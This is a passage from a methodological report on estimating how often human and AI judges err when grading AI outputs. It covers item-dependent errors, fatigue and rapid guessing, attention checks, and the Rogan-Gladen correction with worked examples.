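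The hard sample contained only 24 right responses, so each judge's false rejection rate has a standard error of about nine percentage points. All seven judges still fell on the same side of 1, which is notable even though they judged the same items and were not independent.

A judge that can't tell right responses from wrong ones and guesses will accept both equally often, so its sensitivity and specificity add up to 1. A judge whose total is below 1 is doing worse than guessing, because it accepts wrong responses more often than right ones. It may be making the same mistake as the model that wrote the response. Item response models can't represent such a judge if they assume that even the worst judges are right half the time on accept-or-reject items. Easy controls, such as empty files, wouldn't reveal the problem either, because they mislead hardly any judges.

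### Errors that recur on the same items

Zhang and Martinez collected ten verdicts per item from each AI judge to see whether its errors were scattered across items or concentrated on a few. They measured this with the intraclass correlation, which here describes how alike a judge's ten verdicts on an item are. It is 0 if a judge with a given error rate errs independently each time, and 1 if its ten verdicts on an item are always identical. They calculated it separately for right and wrong responses, because otherwise a judge would get a high correlation simply by telling them apart.

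On the standard sample, the correlation between verdicts on the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across judges and prompts. Ten verdicts on an item therefore carried as much information as one or two independent verdicts. The correlation was not clearly related to model size.

Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 10% of wrong responses, and it judges each one ten times. If its errors were independent across runs, it would judge about 35% of these responses correctly in all ten runs and almost never get one wrong in all ten. If its errors on the same response have a correlation of 0.8, Zhang and Martinez's statistical model implies that it gets about 85% of them right every time and 5.5% wrong every time. After one wrong verdict on a response, its chance of getting the same response wrong again is 82%.

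These correlations suggest that random slips, which a judge usually wouldn't repeat on the next run, account for only a small part of an AI judge's errors, even on the easier set. Most errors depend on the item. Difficulty could cause them, but an ambiguous item or a wrong label would produce the same pattern. Zhang and Martinez found some items whose labels were hard to settle, but didn't check the labels systematically.

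In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) avoided wrong labels by constructing the answers. Each answer to a science question included some of the claims on a ten-line checklist, and often had a similar but different sentence in place of a missing claim. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, judged which claims were present. It gave usable verdicts on 180 answers and was wrong on 4.7% of the checklist lines.

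Those errors were also concentrated in a few checklist lines, with five of the 130 lines accounting for 25 of the 85 errors. Each line came up in about 14 answers, so the judge erred roughly 36% of the time on the five worst lines and 3.5% of the time on the others. Choosing the worst lines after seeing the results exaggerates this difference, but the average error rate of 4.7% is still a poor guide to how often the judge errs on a particular line. In almost all the errors, the judge accepted a claim that was missing. It accepted 10.4% of missing claims and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present.

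If judges could tell which items were hard for them, an evaluator could ask them and adjust the expected error rate. Zhang and Martinez tried this by having each judge rate the difficulty of its task from 1 to 5. Error increased steadily with rated difficulty for six of the seven judges, but the rank correlation between an item's rated difficulty and the judge's error on it was only 0.18 to 0.31. Accounting for the ratings removed between 0% and 35% of the excess variance, which is the variation between items beyond what independent errors would produce. For four of the six judges with usable figures, it removed less than 15%.

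An AI judge's difficulty ratings do little to help an evaluator find its errors, partly because the judges called almost everything easy. One of them rated the difficulty of all 250 items as 1 or 2, and another gave the lowest rating to 181 of the 244 items it rated.

### One error rate per judge, or one that varies between items

Dawid and Skene's model, which leaves out difficulty, can estimate each judge's false acceptance and false rejection rates from the judges' verdicts alone. It assumes that, given the right verdict on an item, the judges' errors on that item are independent.

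Zhang and Martinez tested a model in this tradition on each judge's repeated verdicts. If a judge accepts a response ten times out of ten, a model that assumes independent errors will almost certainly classify the response as correct. When a judge makes the same error every time, the model therefore counts those errors as correct verdicts and underestimates the judge's error rate.

The estimated sum of the false acceptance and false rejection rates was too low in all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and item set, typically by 0.31. The model's 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate never contained the rate calculated from the human labels.

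Zhang and Martinez then let the chance of error vary between items by adding one parameter for the correlation between verdicts on the same item. The 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate now contained the rate from the human labels in 90% of cases on the standard sample, but in only 57% on the hard sample. Most of the misses on the hard sample came from the judges without reference answers, because their model assumes that a judge accepts right responses more often than wrong ones.

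Letting errors vary between items doesn't fully correct the estimates, even when that assumption holds. In a simulation with a true sum of 0.25, a correlation of 0.75 and ten verdicts per item, the model with constant error rates underestimated the sum by 0.17, and the model with varying rates underestimated it by 0.10. When nearly all errors recur, one judge's verdicts contain little information to distinguish a consistent error from a consistently correct verdict. The varying-rate model also doesn't identify what makes an item hard, so it can't predict the error rate on a set of items harder than the one it was fitted to.

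Researchers have used the same mathematics to let error rates vary between human judges instead of between items. *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (2021), a study of forensic examiners' errors in comparing firearm evidence, gives each examiner an individual error probability and finds strong evidence that these probabilities differ. Judges' ranking can carry over from easy to hard items only if judges have such lasting differences. But these differences don't show that the examiners who err most on easy comparisons also err most on hard ones.

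### What item response studies find about hard items

Researchers have also begun to estimate how hard individual items are for AI judges. In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 open-weight models grade students' short answers to science questions from two datasets, SciEntsBank and Beetle. The graders chose among five labels, such as "correct", "contradictory" and "partially correct, incomplete". The researchers fitted a Rasch model with an adjustment for how well each grader handled each question, then divided the answers into five equal groups by estimated difficulty.

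Accuracy fell with each step up in difficulty. In the hardest group of SciEntsBank answers, Gemma-3-12B chose the right label 16.6% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 2.1% of the time. Choosing among the five labels at random would give 20%. But the researchers estimated difficulty from the same graders' errors, so the hardest answers are those that most of the graders got wrong, and some fall in accuracy was inevitable.

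Better evidence that the difficulty is real comes from splitting the AI graders randomly into two groups and estimating each answer's difficulty separately in each group. The two sets of estimates correlated at about 0.79 on both datasets, so an answer that was hard for one group was usually hard for the other. These hard answers could again include some with wrong or debatable labels.

The ranking of three graders reversed on the hardest answers. Over all SciEntsBank answers, Qwen3.5-9B was right 50.8% of the time, Phi-3-medium 49.9% and OpenChat-3.5 44.6%. In the hardest group, OpenChat-3.5 was right 15.9% of the time, compared with 5.8% for Phi-3-medium and 4.1% for Qwen3.5-9B. Some of this reversal may come from how the groups were made, because a grader whose errors differ from the others' will do relatively well on answers that most graders miss.

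The judges' estimated abilities were very stable across random halves of the answers, with a correlation above 0.99. This doesn't support using easy items to rank judges, because each half contained both easy and hard answers. The ranking was less stable between the two datasets, where the published abilities have a rank correlation of about 0.69. OpenChat-3.5, for example, ranks eighth on SciEntsBank and first on Beetle.

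As answers got harder, the graders more often chose "partially correct, incomplete" for answers that belonged under other labels. They also often marked hard answers that were partially correct as fully correct. An answer's length had almost no correlation with its difficulty, but answers further in meaning from the reference answer tended to be harder. So, at least for short answers like these, an evaluator can't make controls as hard as the ordinary items just by making them equally long.

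People and AI judges have trouble with different items. In the study of news summaries described earlier, Cong and colleagues compared how far each group's ratings deviated from a statistical model's predictions. Across 6,400 combinations of a summary and a quality such as coherence, the deviations for people and for AI models had a correlation of only 0.145. Larger models didn't bring the two groups closer. Estimates of the summaries' quality from three human experts and from the seven models with at least 7 billion parameters had a rank correlation of 0.69, but the two groups' deviations had a rank correlation of only 0.09.

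About 23% of the combinations were easy for people and hard for the AI models, close to the 25% expected if the deviations were unrelated and each group was split at its own median. The deviations also include ordinary disagreement and flaws in the statistical model, and this noise would lower the correlation. Even so, the result gives evaluators little reason to expect an AI judge's errors to increase with difficulty as measured by human judgments.

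An item response model can also leave out how hard each item is to judge. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) fits a model in which the estimated trait is the quality of the output, and different wordings of the prompt serve as the test questions. This can show whether a judge's scores depend on typing errors or line breaks in the prompt, but a judge that makes the same mistake under every wording would look consistent.

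Choi and colleagues also treat a value below 0.7 on one reliability statistic as a sign that a model can't judge. Zhu objects that this statistic depends on how much the outputs differ in quality. Zhu shows this with a related measure, KR-20, which was 0.522 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.523 for verdicts without any errors. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers became more varied. An evaluator needs hard items with known correct verdicts to find out how often a judge errs on them.

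### Whether the better judges stay ahead

There is a good argument that judges' rankings should carry over from easy items to hard ones, even though their error rates don't. If one general ability determines how well a judge does on easy and hard items, the abler judge will have the lower error rate on both. Under the Rasch model, this holds for every pair of judges and every item, however hard. Slips and special skills can change the rankings, but general ability might still matter most.

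Yan and colleagues' results provide some support for the idea that error rates on easy items carry over to hard ones. They tested 21 general-purpose AI models as judges, with error rates on the standard set ranging from 4% to 56%. The judges' accuracy on the standard set and on the hard set had a rank correlation of 0.90. Four of the five judges with the most errors on the standard set were also in the bottom five on the hard set, where Llama-4-Scout replaced Qwen3-1.7B. Easy items can evidently identify very weak judges, which agrees with Liu and colleagues' earlier finding that annotators who failed golden questions also did worse on other fairly clear items.

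Much of the correlation comes from those weak judges. Twelve of the 21 models had error rates between 4.2% and 8.0% on the standard set, and the rank correlation among these twelve is only 0.54. Their error rates on the hard set range from 12.1% to 37.6%. A company choosing an AI judge would probably choose among models like these, since it would already have ruled out models that fail on easy items.

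Three of the twelve judges had helped select the hard items, which put them at a disadvantage on those items. Among the other nine, the rank correlation is 0.73, and the four best judges keep the same order on both sets. General ability therefore seems to preserve more of the ranking than the figure of 0.54 suggests, although nine judges are too few for a precise estimate.

A ceiling effect weakens the ranking among good judges. Like the two invented judges on the controls, they make too few errors on easy items to be told apart. By the same sample-size formula, an evaluator would need about 7,000 standard items per judge to distinguish Qwen3-32B's error rate of 4.2% from gpt-oss-20b's 5.2%. On the hard set, where their error rates are 28.2% and 15.7% respectively, about 170 items per judge would be enough.

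VerifyBench's standard items are also harder than typical controls, so the ceiling effect would usually be worse with controls such as an empty file. Zhu found an extreme case on an earlier, easier version of the checklist task, where scores from judges in the same model family correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 with the right scores. This left no errors to study, so Zhu had to build a harder version.

More items would remove the effect of chance, but they wouldn't help if the judges have different strengths. Yan and colleagues also tested models trained specifically to check answers, including xVerify-0.5B-I, which has only about half a billion parameters. It erred on 17.5% of the standard items, four times as often as Qwen3-32B, but on the hard items its error rate was 21.9%, compared with 28.2% for Qwen3-32B. The way the hard items were selected counted against Qwen3-32B, and the hard set's larger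 share of wrong responses would favour xVerify-0.5B-I if it tends to reject too many responses. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who chose between the two by their results on the standard set would have picked the judge that made more errors on the hard set.

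## Attention, effort and fatigue

Judges make more errors of ability on hard items, but their lapses of attention might be equally common on easy and hard ones. If a reviewer slips on 3% of the items she is able to decide, regardless of difficulty, the controls at least measure her rate of slips correctly. But checking a long report takes far more effort than noticing that a file is empty, and a tired or hurried reviewer may put less effort into the items that need it most. The evidence below comes from people, because an AI judge that starts afresh on each item doesn't tire during the day.

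### Three ways fatigue could act

Fatigue could cause random errors on easy and hard items alike. Suppose the stronger judge in the earlier example stops paying attention on 10% of items, whatever their difficulty, and clicks "accept" or "reject" at random. Her error rate rises from 3.1% to 7.8% on the controls and from 26.5% to 28.9% on the hard items. The increase is smaller on the hard items because she would have got more of them wrong anyway.

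A judge might give up only on items that take a lot of work. If she guesses on a random 20% of the hard items and on none of the controls, her error rate on the hard items rises to 31.2% and her error rate on the controls stays the same. The rise is smaller if she gives up mainly on items she couldn't have decided, since she would have guessed on those even after an hour's work.

Fatigue could also lower her ability, so that she still reads everything but can no longer follow a complicated argument. If her ability falls from 1 to 0, she becomes the weaker judge in the example. Her control error rate barely changes, but she now errs on 41.4% of the hard items.

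| Change in the stronger judge | Error rate on controls | Error rate on hard items |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 26.5% |
| Guesses on 10% of all items | 7.8% | 28.9% |
| Guesses on 20% of hard items only | 3.1% | 31.2% |
| Ability falls from 1 to 0 | 3.5% | 41.4% |

An evaluator would need about 360 controls before the change and 360 after it to detect guessing on 10% of all items, by the sample-size formula used earlier. Detecting the fall in ability would again take about 31,000 each time, and no number of controls would reveal guessing that happens only on hard items. A steady error rate on controls is therefore good evidence that a reviewer hasn't started clicking at random, but very weak evidence that she judges hard items as well at 5 p.m. as she did at 9 a.m.

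### Items that take more effort

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) measured how people's work changes when an item demands more effort. The researchers paid workers to draw a box around every face in an image. The 140 images had between one and 14 faces, with ten images for each number. Images with potentially ambiguous faces, such as statues, were left out. The researchers scored each face by how well the worker's box overlapped the correct one, and gave missed faces zero.

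As the number of faces in an image rose, workers' average score fell, and so did the share of faces they found. Having more chances to miss a face can't explain the lower share, because a worker who misses each face with the same probability will find the same share on average, however many faces there are. Workers also spent less time per face in crowded images, which suggests that they took less care. But crowded images probably have smaller faces, which workers were worse at finding, so difficulty may explain some of the fall.

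Workers earned the same for an image with 14 faces as for one with eight, which gave them a reason to hurry. This doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the average score was 69.1 when they were paid by the number of faces and 73.7 when they weren't. Splitting the work into tasks of at most three faces kept the time per face steady but didn't raise the score either. Two other common remedies lowered the score, to 59.5 for a bonus after the task and to 55.6 for passing the image from one worker to the next.

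Only *visible gold* helped, raising the average score to 75.5. These control items show workers the correct boxes and a score right after they answer. An improved version, which varied how often the controls appeared and attached consequences to the results, scored about 7% higher than the original set-up. Even with visible gold, scores fell as the number of faces rose. Feedback on control items may therefore improve reviewers' work, but a company can't assume that reviewers are equally careful with short and long items.

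Showing people the same item twice is a more direct way to separate slips from errors that depend on the item. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, had people search for a letter T among Ls and showed them each display twice, with the repeats mixed in with other displays. Someone who misses 10% of the Ts each time will miss the same T twice on 1% of the displays that have one if the misses are random, and on 10% if the misses depend entirely on the display.

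For a mixture of the two, Li and colleagues estimate the share of displays on which the person will always miss the T as

*d* = (*P*₁₂ − *P*₁*P*₂) / (1 − *P*₁ − *P*₂ + *P*₁₂),

where *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the miss rates at the first and second showing and *P*₁₂ is the share of Ts missed both times. If *P*₁ and *P*₂ are both 10% and *P*₁₂ is 4%, then *d* is about 3.6%, and the person randomly misses about 6.7% of the Ts on the remaining displays.

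When the letters were white on a plain grey background, *d* was not clearly different from zero, so almost all the misses were random. The researchers then used letters in various shades of grey on a noisy background designed to look roughly like a mammogram. People missed more Ts and repeated some of their misses, mostly on Ts that hardly stood out from the background. Misses of clearer Ts were still largely random.

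These results fit the idea that controls measure little besides slips. They also show that people still miss at random when the target is hard to see, but they do not show that the rate is the same as on clear targets. By contrast, Zhang and Martinez's AI judges repeated most of their errors, even on the easier set.

People showed no sign of fatigue in the experiment with clear letters. They randomly missed fewer Ts at the second showing, which on average came later in the session, so practice may have outweighed any tiredness. In the two experiments with noisy backgrounds, the random miss rate didn't change significantly. But each search took only seconds, and a day of reading financial reports may tire people in ways that a few hundred letter searches don't.

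### Rapid guessing and the end of a long session

Students who take a test that doesn't count towards their grade sometimes answer without reading the question. Researchers call this *rapid guessing* and detect it from response times. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes one rule, which flags an answer if it took less than 10% of the average time for that question or 10 seconds, whichever is lower.

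Wise and DeMars (2006), in *An Application of Item Response Time*, built rapid guessing into an item response model. Their *effort-moderated* model uses the usual formula, with discrimination, difficulty and guessing, for answers that took long enough. For rapid guesses, it sets the probability of a right answer at the chance level, regardless of the student's ability or the question's difficulty. In both real and simulated data with rapid guessing, this model fitted better than the usual one and gave more accurate estimates of the questions' properties.

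An item's difficulty may affect whether someone makes a rapid guess, though it doesn't affect whether that guess is right. According to *The Effects of Personalized Nudges on Cognitively Disengaged Student Behavior*, students may glance at a question, estimate its difficulty and the effort it needs, and then decide whether to try. *Understanding and Mitigating the Impact of Low Effort on Common Uses*, a 2025 set of slides from NCME, a professional body for educational testing, lists overly demanding tasks and mental fatigue as the test goes on among the reasons for low effort. Both explanations are plausible, but neither source reports how much guessing increases with difficulty. Studies also disagree about whether more able students guess less often.

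Rapid guessing is hard to detect with easy controls because a glance is enough to judge them correctly. Suppose a reviewer spends five seconds on every item. She can see that a file is empty in that time, so her control error rate may be 3%, the same as a careful colleague's. But she can't check a 40-page report that quickly, and if she guesses at random, she will be wrong on about half of the long reports.

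Response times would reveal a reviewer who rushes through long reports. A 10-second minimum would catch her if she answered almost immediately, but it would miss a reviewer who spends one minute on a report that takes others 20. An evaluator needs to base the limit on how long the task usually takes.

Effort can also decline over days or weeks. *Changes in rapid-guessing behavior over a series of assessments* (2007) followed university students who took eight tests over four weeks and received course points for finishing them, regardless of their scores. The researchers varied the order of the tests. Students made more effort and scored higher on a test when they took it in the first week instead of the last. The difference in scores shrank when the researchers used the effort-moderated model, so rapid guessing explains at least part of the decline. The study compared scores on whole tests,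 so we can't tell from it whether students lost more on easy or hard questions.

The same thing can happen within a session. Researchers call a fall in performance on later questions a *position effect*. In *The Onset of Rapid-Guessing Behavior Over the Course of Testing Time*, Lindner, Lüdtke and Nagy (2019) gave a low-stakes test of 36 science questions to 401 pupils in the fifth and sixth grades. They modelled when pupils started to guess rapidly and how this related to general cognitive ability, working memory and enjoyment of the task. Judges may likewise tire at different points, in which case an average over the whole session describes few of them well.

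An evaluator who compares early controls with late ones can detect tired judges who guess on items of every difficulty. A quiz at the start can't detect them, because it tests judges only when they are fresh. But even late controls would probably miss a fall in ability.

Evaluators can also prevent some fatigue by giving each person less work. For *PhyGround*, Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) recruited 459 people to rate whether AI-generated videos obey the laws of physics. Each person rated about 12.6 videos on average, compared with 1,700 in VideoPhy-2, an earlier benchmark. They also showed each person the videos in a random order, which spreads any remaining fatigue across the AI systems. This keeps the comparison between systems fair, but any ratings people made while tired are still in the data.

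### Faults that seldom occur

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in an artificial baggage-screening task by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did. The equivalent error for a judge is a false acceptance. A reviewer who has accepted 200 good reports in a row may accept a bad one that she would have caught if half of the reports had been bad.

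This *prevalence effect* doesn't require any change in difficulty. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancer rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in their ordinary work than in that session. The cases were identical, so they can't explain the difference, though radiologists may also have been more careful in a special session for other reasons.

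Rarity also matters when the target is easy to find. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite an experiment in which the low-prevalence effect persisted for targets that differ from everything around them in a simple visual feature. A reviewer's false acceptance rate therefore depends on how many bad outputs she has been seeing, as well as on her ability and the item. This doesn't show whether rarity adds more errors on hard items than on easy ones.

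A qualification quiz with equal numbers of good and bad outputs, as Appen recommends for its test questions, can underestimate the false acceptance rate on a job where bad outputs are rare. Controls mixed into the job partly avoid this problem because the reviewer judges them in the same stream as everything else, but adding them also changes how common bad outputs are.

Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to search for a T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the ordinary displays. In one condition, they mixed 50 extra displays into the 250 ordinary ones, all with a T, and showed the student where it was after each response. This raised the overall share of displays with a T to 25%. Students in this condition found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays and still very rarely reported a T that wasn't there. Airports already use a similar system, which adds images of fictitious weapons to X-rays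 of passengers' bags and tells the screener afterwards.

The benefit depended on what the extra displays contained. In another experiment, students looked for two targets, a T and an O, and the researchers varied how often each appeared in the extra displays. Students improved more on the target that appeared there more often. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at letters that shared features with the frequent target, but didn't examine more letters overall before giving up.

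If reviewers respond in the same way, a company that plants empty files will train its reviewers to look for empty files. They will then catch those more often than equally obvious faults that the company never plants, such as a report addressed to the wrong client. The error rate on controls would therefore understate the error rate on ordinary work, even if both were equally difficult. This goes some way beyond the evidence, since reviewers reading reports may respond to controls differently from students searching for letters.

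Adding known bad items also has a mixed record as a remedy. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it didn't improve target detection over having two people screen each case. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in which only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find rare ones. The bursts also led people to report more targets that weren't there, which for a reviewer would mean rejecting good work.

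### What a failed check means

Evaluators usually interpret a wrong verdict on an obvious control as carelessness. Survey researchers interpret wrong answers to *attention checks* the same way. These are questions they expect any attentive person to answer in a particular way. In one, people say whether they agree with the statement "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns".

Curran and Hauser (2019), in *I'm paid biweekly, just not by leprechauns*, had people speak aloud while they answered a series of such questions. Some people gave the "wrong" answer for a good reason. In examples that Rosenzweig, Edelman and Moss quote from the study, one person agreed with a statement about being paid biweekly by leprechauns because they were paid every two weeks, though not by leprechauns. Another agreed with a statement about "parabanjology", an invented subject, because it sounded interesting and they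 didn't want to rule it out.

Curran and Hauser found that such answers were only occasional overall, but much more common for some questions than for others. Questions developed specifically as attention checks worked better than ones researchers had borrowed or made up for the occasion. The wording can make a large difference. The polling company Morning Consult tried a check that told people to select only one item from a list, then to ignore that instruction and select two particular items. More than half of the respondents failed, and many of those who failed had selected one of the two items.

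Controls for AI outputs can have the same flaw. Suppose someone asks an agent for a list of overdue invoices, and the company plants an empty spreadsheet as an obviously bad response. A reviewer who checks the accounts and finds no overdue invoices may reasonably accept the empty spreadsheet. The company would count this as a slip, although the reviewer was more careful than the person who made the control. The company can find such cases by asking reviewers to explain their verdicts on the controls they fail.

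A failed check doesn't always predict what someone does on other questions. Kung, Kwok and Brown (2018), in *Are Attention Check Questions a Threat to Scale Validity?*, put two types of check into a questionnaire about behaviour at work. One type told people which number to select. The 21 people who failed at least one of these checks gave significantly lower ratings than everyone else on the rest of the questionnaire. The other type hid the real instruction at the end of a long paragraph. Another 21 people failed it, but their ratings didn't differ from the others'. Perhaps these people were careless only with items that take effort to read, so they skimmed the long paragraph but read the short questions properly.

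### Controls that judges recognise

Attention checks can also change how people answer later questions. Kung and colleagues describe experiments by Hauser and Schwarz (2015) in which people who had just answered an attention check spent longer on a reasoning task and relied less on intuition. Apparently, they inferred from the check that the researchers cared whether they were paying attention.

Kung and colleagues tested whether this affects questionnaires. They randomly assigned 451 people to answer 24 questions with or without two embedded checks, and another 365 people to answer them with or without the long check beforehand. Average ratings with and without checks were almost the same, at 5.64 and 5.54 out of 7 in one study and 5.33 and 5.29 in the other. People also seemed to understand the questions the same way, apart from a small difference on one question in the study with embedded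 checks.

These results are only partly reassuring for evaluators. The questions were about concrete behaviour, such as taking extra breaks, and Kung and colleagues warn that checks might have a stronger effect when questions are complex or ambiguous. Deciding whether a financial model is sound is more like Hauser and Schwarz's reasoning task than like rating one's own habits. Checks may well make reviewers more careful on hard items too. That would benefit the company, but error rates measured with checks wouldn't apply to the same job without them.

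Extra care that reviewers take only on the controls is a bigger problem for the control error rate. Suppose a reviewer recognises 60% of the controls and never slips on those, but slips on 7.5% of the controls she takes for ordinary work. She then slips on 3% of all the controls, but on 7.5% of equally easy ordinary items.

Reviewers can learn to recognise controls if the company has only a few, because the same ones keep coming up. Hettiachchi and colleagues note that workers have flagged repeated gold questions. A control can also be too obvious. Kung and colleagues point out that a check needs an explicit right answer so that a wrong one indicates inattention, and that this lets anyone who reads it see that it is a trap. An empty file is also easy to recognise as a control if the agent never produces one in its ordinary work.

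Survey researchers have tried to make their checks less conspicuous. The Psychonomic Society's *Out-thinking sub-optimal survey responders* describes newer sets of questions that blend into a questionnaire, and an open database of more than 660 questions. A company could similarly introduce a clear fault into real outputs from its agent, such as by deleting a section that the request explicitly asked for. Reviewers would have to read these controls as they read ordinary work, so the controls would measure their slips more realistically. But some reviewers might miss the fault because it is hard to find, and the company would again have to separate slips from errors of ability.

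## Correcting scores with error rates measured on other items

Evaluators often want to know what share of an AI system's outputs are good, but a judge's errors distort the estimate. It comes out too low if the judge rejects many good outputs and too high if the judge accepts many bad ones. An evaluator who knows how often the judge makes each kind of error can correct the estimate with some algebra. But evaluators may measure those error rates on one set of items and use them to correct the scores on another.

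### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for AI judges. The correction uses the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of good outputs the judge accepts, and *specificity*, the share of bad outputs the judge rejects.

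Let *G* be the true share of good outputs and *A* the share the judge accepts. The accepted outputs are the good ones that the judge rightly accepts plus the bad ones that the judge wrongly accepts:

*A* = *G* × sensitivity + (1 − *G*) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for *G* gives

*G* = (*A* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The denominator is called Youden's index, *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge who accepts good and bad outputs equally often. If *J* is 0, the acceptance rate carries no information about *G*, and the formula divides by zero. If *J* is small, the formula magnifies every error in its inputs.

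Lee and colleagues use the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If half of the outputs are good, the judge accepts 60% of them (45% that are good and 15% that are bad), and the formula recovers the true share, (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 50%. Without the correction, this judge's acceptance rate is too high when fewer than 75% of the outputs are good and too low when more than 75% are. METR's division by 68%, described earlier, is the special case in which the judge never accepts a bad output.

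### When borrowed error rates are valid

The formula is exact if it uses the sensitivity and specificity for the outputs the evaluator is scoring. Error rates measured on other items are valid if the probability of each verdict depends only on whether the output is truly good. This is the *invariance premise*, which Dawid and Skene's model of annotators also assumes.

In practice, the correction only requires a judge's average sensitivity and specificity to be the same on the items used to measure them as on the items being scored, even if some items are harder than others. A random sample of the outputs being scored meets this condition, apart from chance differences, but controls chosen for their obvious answers probably don't.

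Lee and colleagues defend the premise by noting that evaluators normally use the same AI judge with the same prompt on both sets. They expect the share of good outputs to change, because labeling is expensive and people keep using one labeled set as new outputs of varying quality arrive. The correction still works in this case, because sensitivity depends only on the good outputs and specificity only on the bad ones. A labeled set in which half the outputs are good therefore works equally well for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and one that succeeds 20%.

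In a simulation, Lee and colleagues kept the share of good outputs at 50% in the set they were scoring and varied it from 25% to 75% in the labelled set. Of the corrections they compared, only the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased. However, they gave the simulated judge the same error rates in both sets, so the simulation can't show whether a real judge's error rates would be the same in both.

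Lee and colleagues also tested the correction on real data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI answers. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs, and the correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models they studied. But they split the pairs at random, using 10% to measure the judge's errors and 90% for scoring. The two parts were equally hard on average, so the experiment doesn't test correction with error rates measured on easier items.

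The same judge can have different error rates on different sets of items. Qwen3-32B's error rate rose from VerifyBench's standard set to its hard set by far more than the different share of wrong responses could explain. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that error rates may not carry over if an answer's length, its style or the type of prompt influences the judge. They suggest measuring error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group's score and then combining the results. They don't list difficulty as an example, but they say elsewhere that the same judge can have higher sensitivity and specificity on easier tasks. An evaluator could also group items by difficulty, but would need hard items whose correct verdicts are known.

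### Correcting hard items with easy controls

The stronger judge in the earlier example is right on about 97% of the controls and 73.5% of the hard items. Suppose these figures apply equally to good and bad outputs, and that 90% of the agent's hard outputs are good. The judge then accepts

0.9 × 0.735 + 0.1 × 0.265 = 68.8%

of them. If the company corrects this figure with the sensitivity and specificity from the controls, it gets

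(0.688 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.97 + 0.97 − 1) = 70%.

Correcting the score with the error rates for hard items would have given (0.688 − 0.265) / 0.47 = 90%. The correction based on the controls moves the score by about one percentage point, but the score should move by 21.

| Truly good | Judge accepts | Corrected with rates from controls | Corrected with rates from hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 68.8% | 70% | 90% |
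| 70% | 59.4% | 60% | 70% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 31.2% | 30% | 10% |

The borrowed error rates give the correct estimate when half of the outputs are good, because the judge's false acceptances and false rejections then cancel out. Otherwise, the estimate is halfway between the truth and 50%. The borrowed rates also halve the measured difference between any two agents whose outputs are equally hard to judge, because *J* is 0.47 on the hard items and 0.94 on the controls, so an agent that is 20 points better would appear to be 10 points better.

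The company couldn't detect this error from a confidence interval. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected score that accounts for sampling error in both sets of items. With 1,000 hard outputs, 100 good controls and 100 bad ones, the formula gives a 95% interval of about 66% to 74%, well below the true 90%. Adding controls would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. If the company had instead measured the judge's errors on 100 good and 100 bad hard outputs, the interval would be about 72% to 100%. That interval would include the true score but be so wide that the company might prefer the narrow one from the controls.

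### A comparison that came out backwards

Error rates borrowed from other items can also make the worse of two systems look like the better one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this with two small AI models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Both answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering many academic subjects. An AI judge read each question and the model's reasoning, but not its final answer, and decided whether the reasoning led to the right option.

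Fiedler set aside a random third of the questions to measure the judge's errors. He measured the judge's sensitivity and specificity on Qwen's answers only and used them to correct both models' scores, to imitate an evaluator who has labels for an existing model but not for a new one.

On the biology questions, Gemma's true accuracy was 0.766 and Qwen's was 0.718, a difference of +0.048. The judge, Mistral Large, accepted 0.699 of Gemma's answers and 0.826 of Qwen's, so the uncorrected difference was −0.127. The correction lowered it further, to −0.330, with a 95% interval from −0.493 to −0.194. An evaluator relying on the corrected result would have wrongly concluded, with apparent confidence, that Gemma was much worse.

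When both scores use the same error rates, the specificity terms in the numerators cancel and the corrected difference is

*G*₁ − *G*₂ = (*A*₁ − *A*₂) / *J*.

Qwen's answers gave a *J* of 0.382, so dividing the difference of −0.127 by *J* gives about −0.33. When *J* is between 0 and 1, dividing by it enlarges the difference without changing its sign. A correction with shared error rates therefore can't fix a comparison if the difference already has the wrong sign.

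Mistral Large's verdicts depended on which model had written the reasoning. It accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Its specificity was low for both, at 0.395 for Qwen and 0.348 for Gemma. For Gemma's answers, *J* was only 0.094, so the judge could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. This is an extreme case, but a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also gave a difference with the wrong sign (−0.218).

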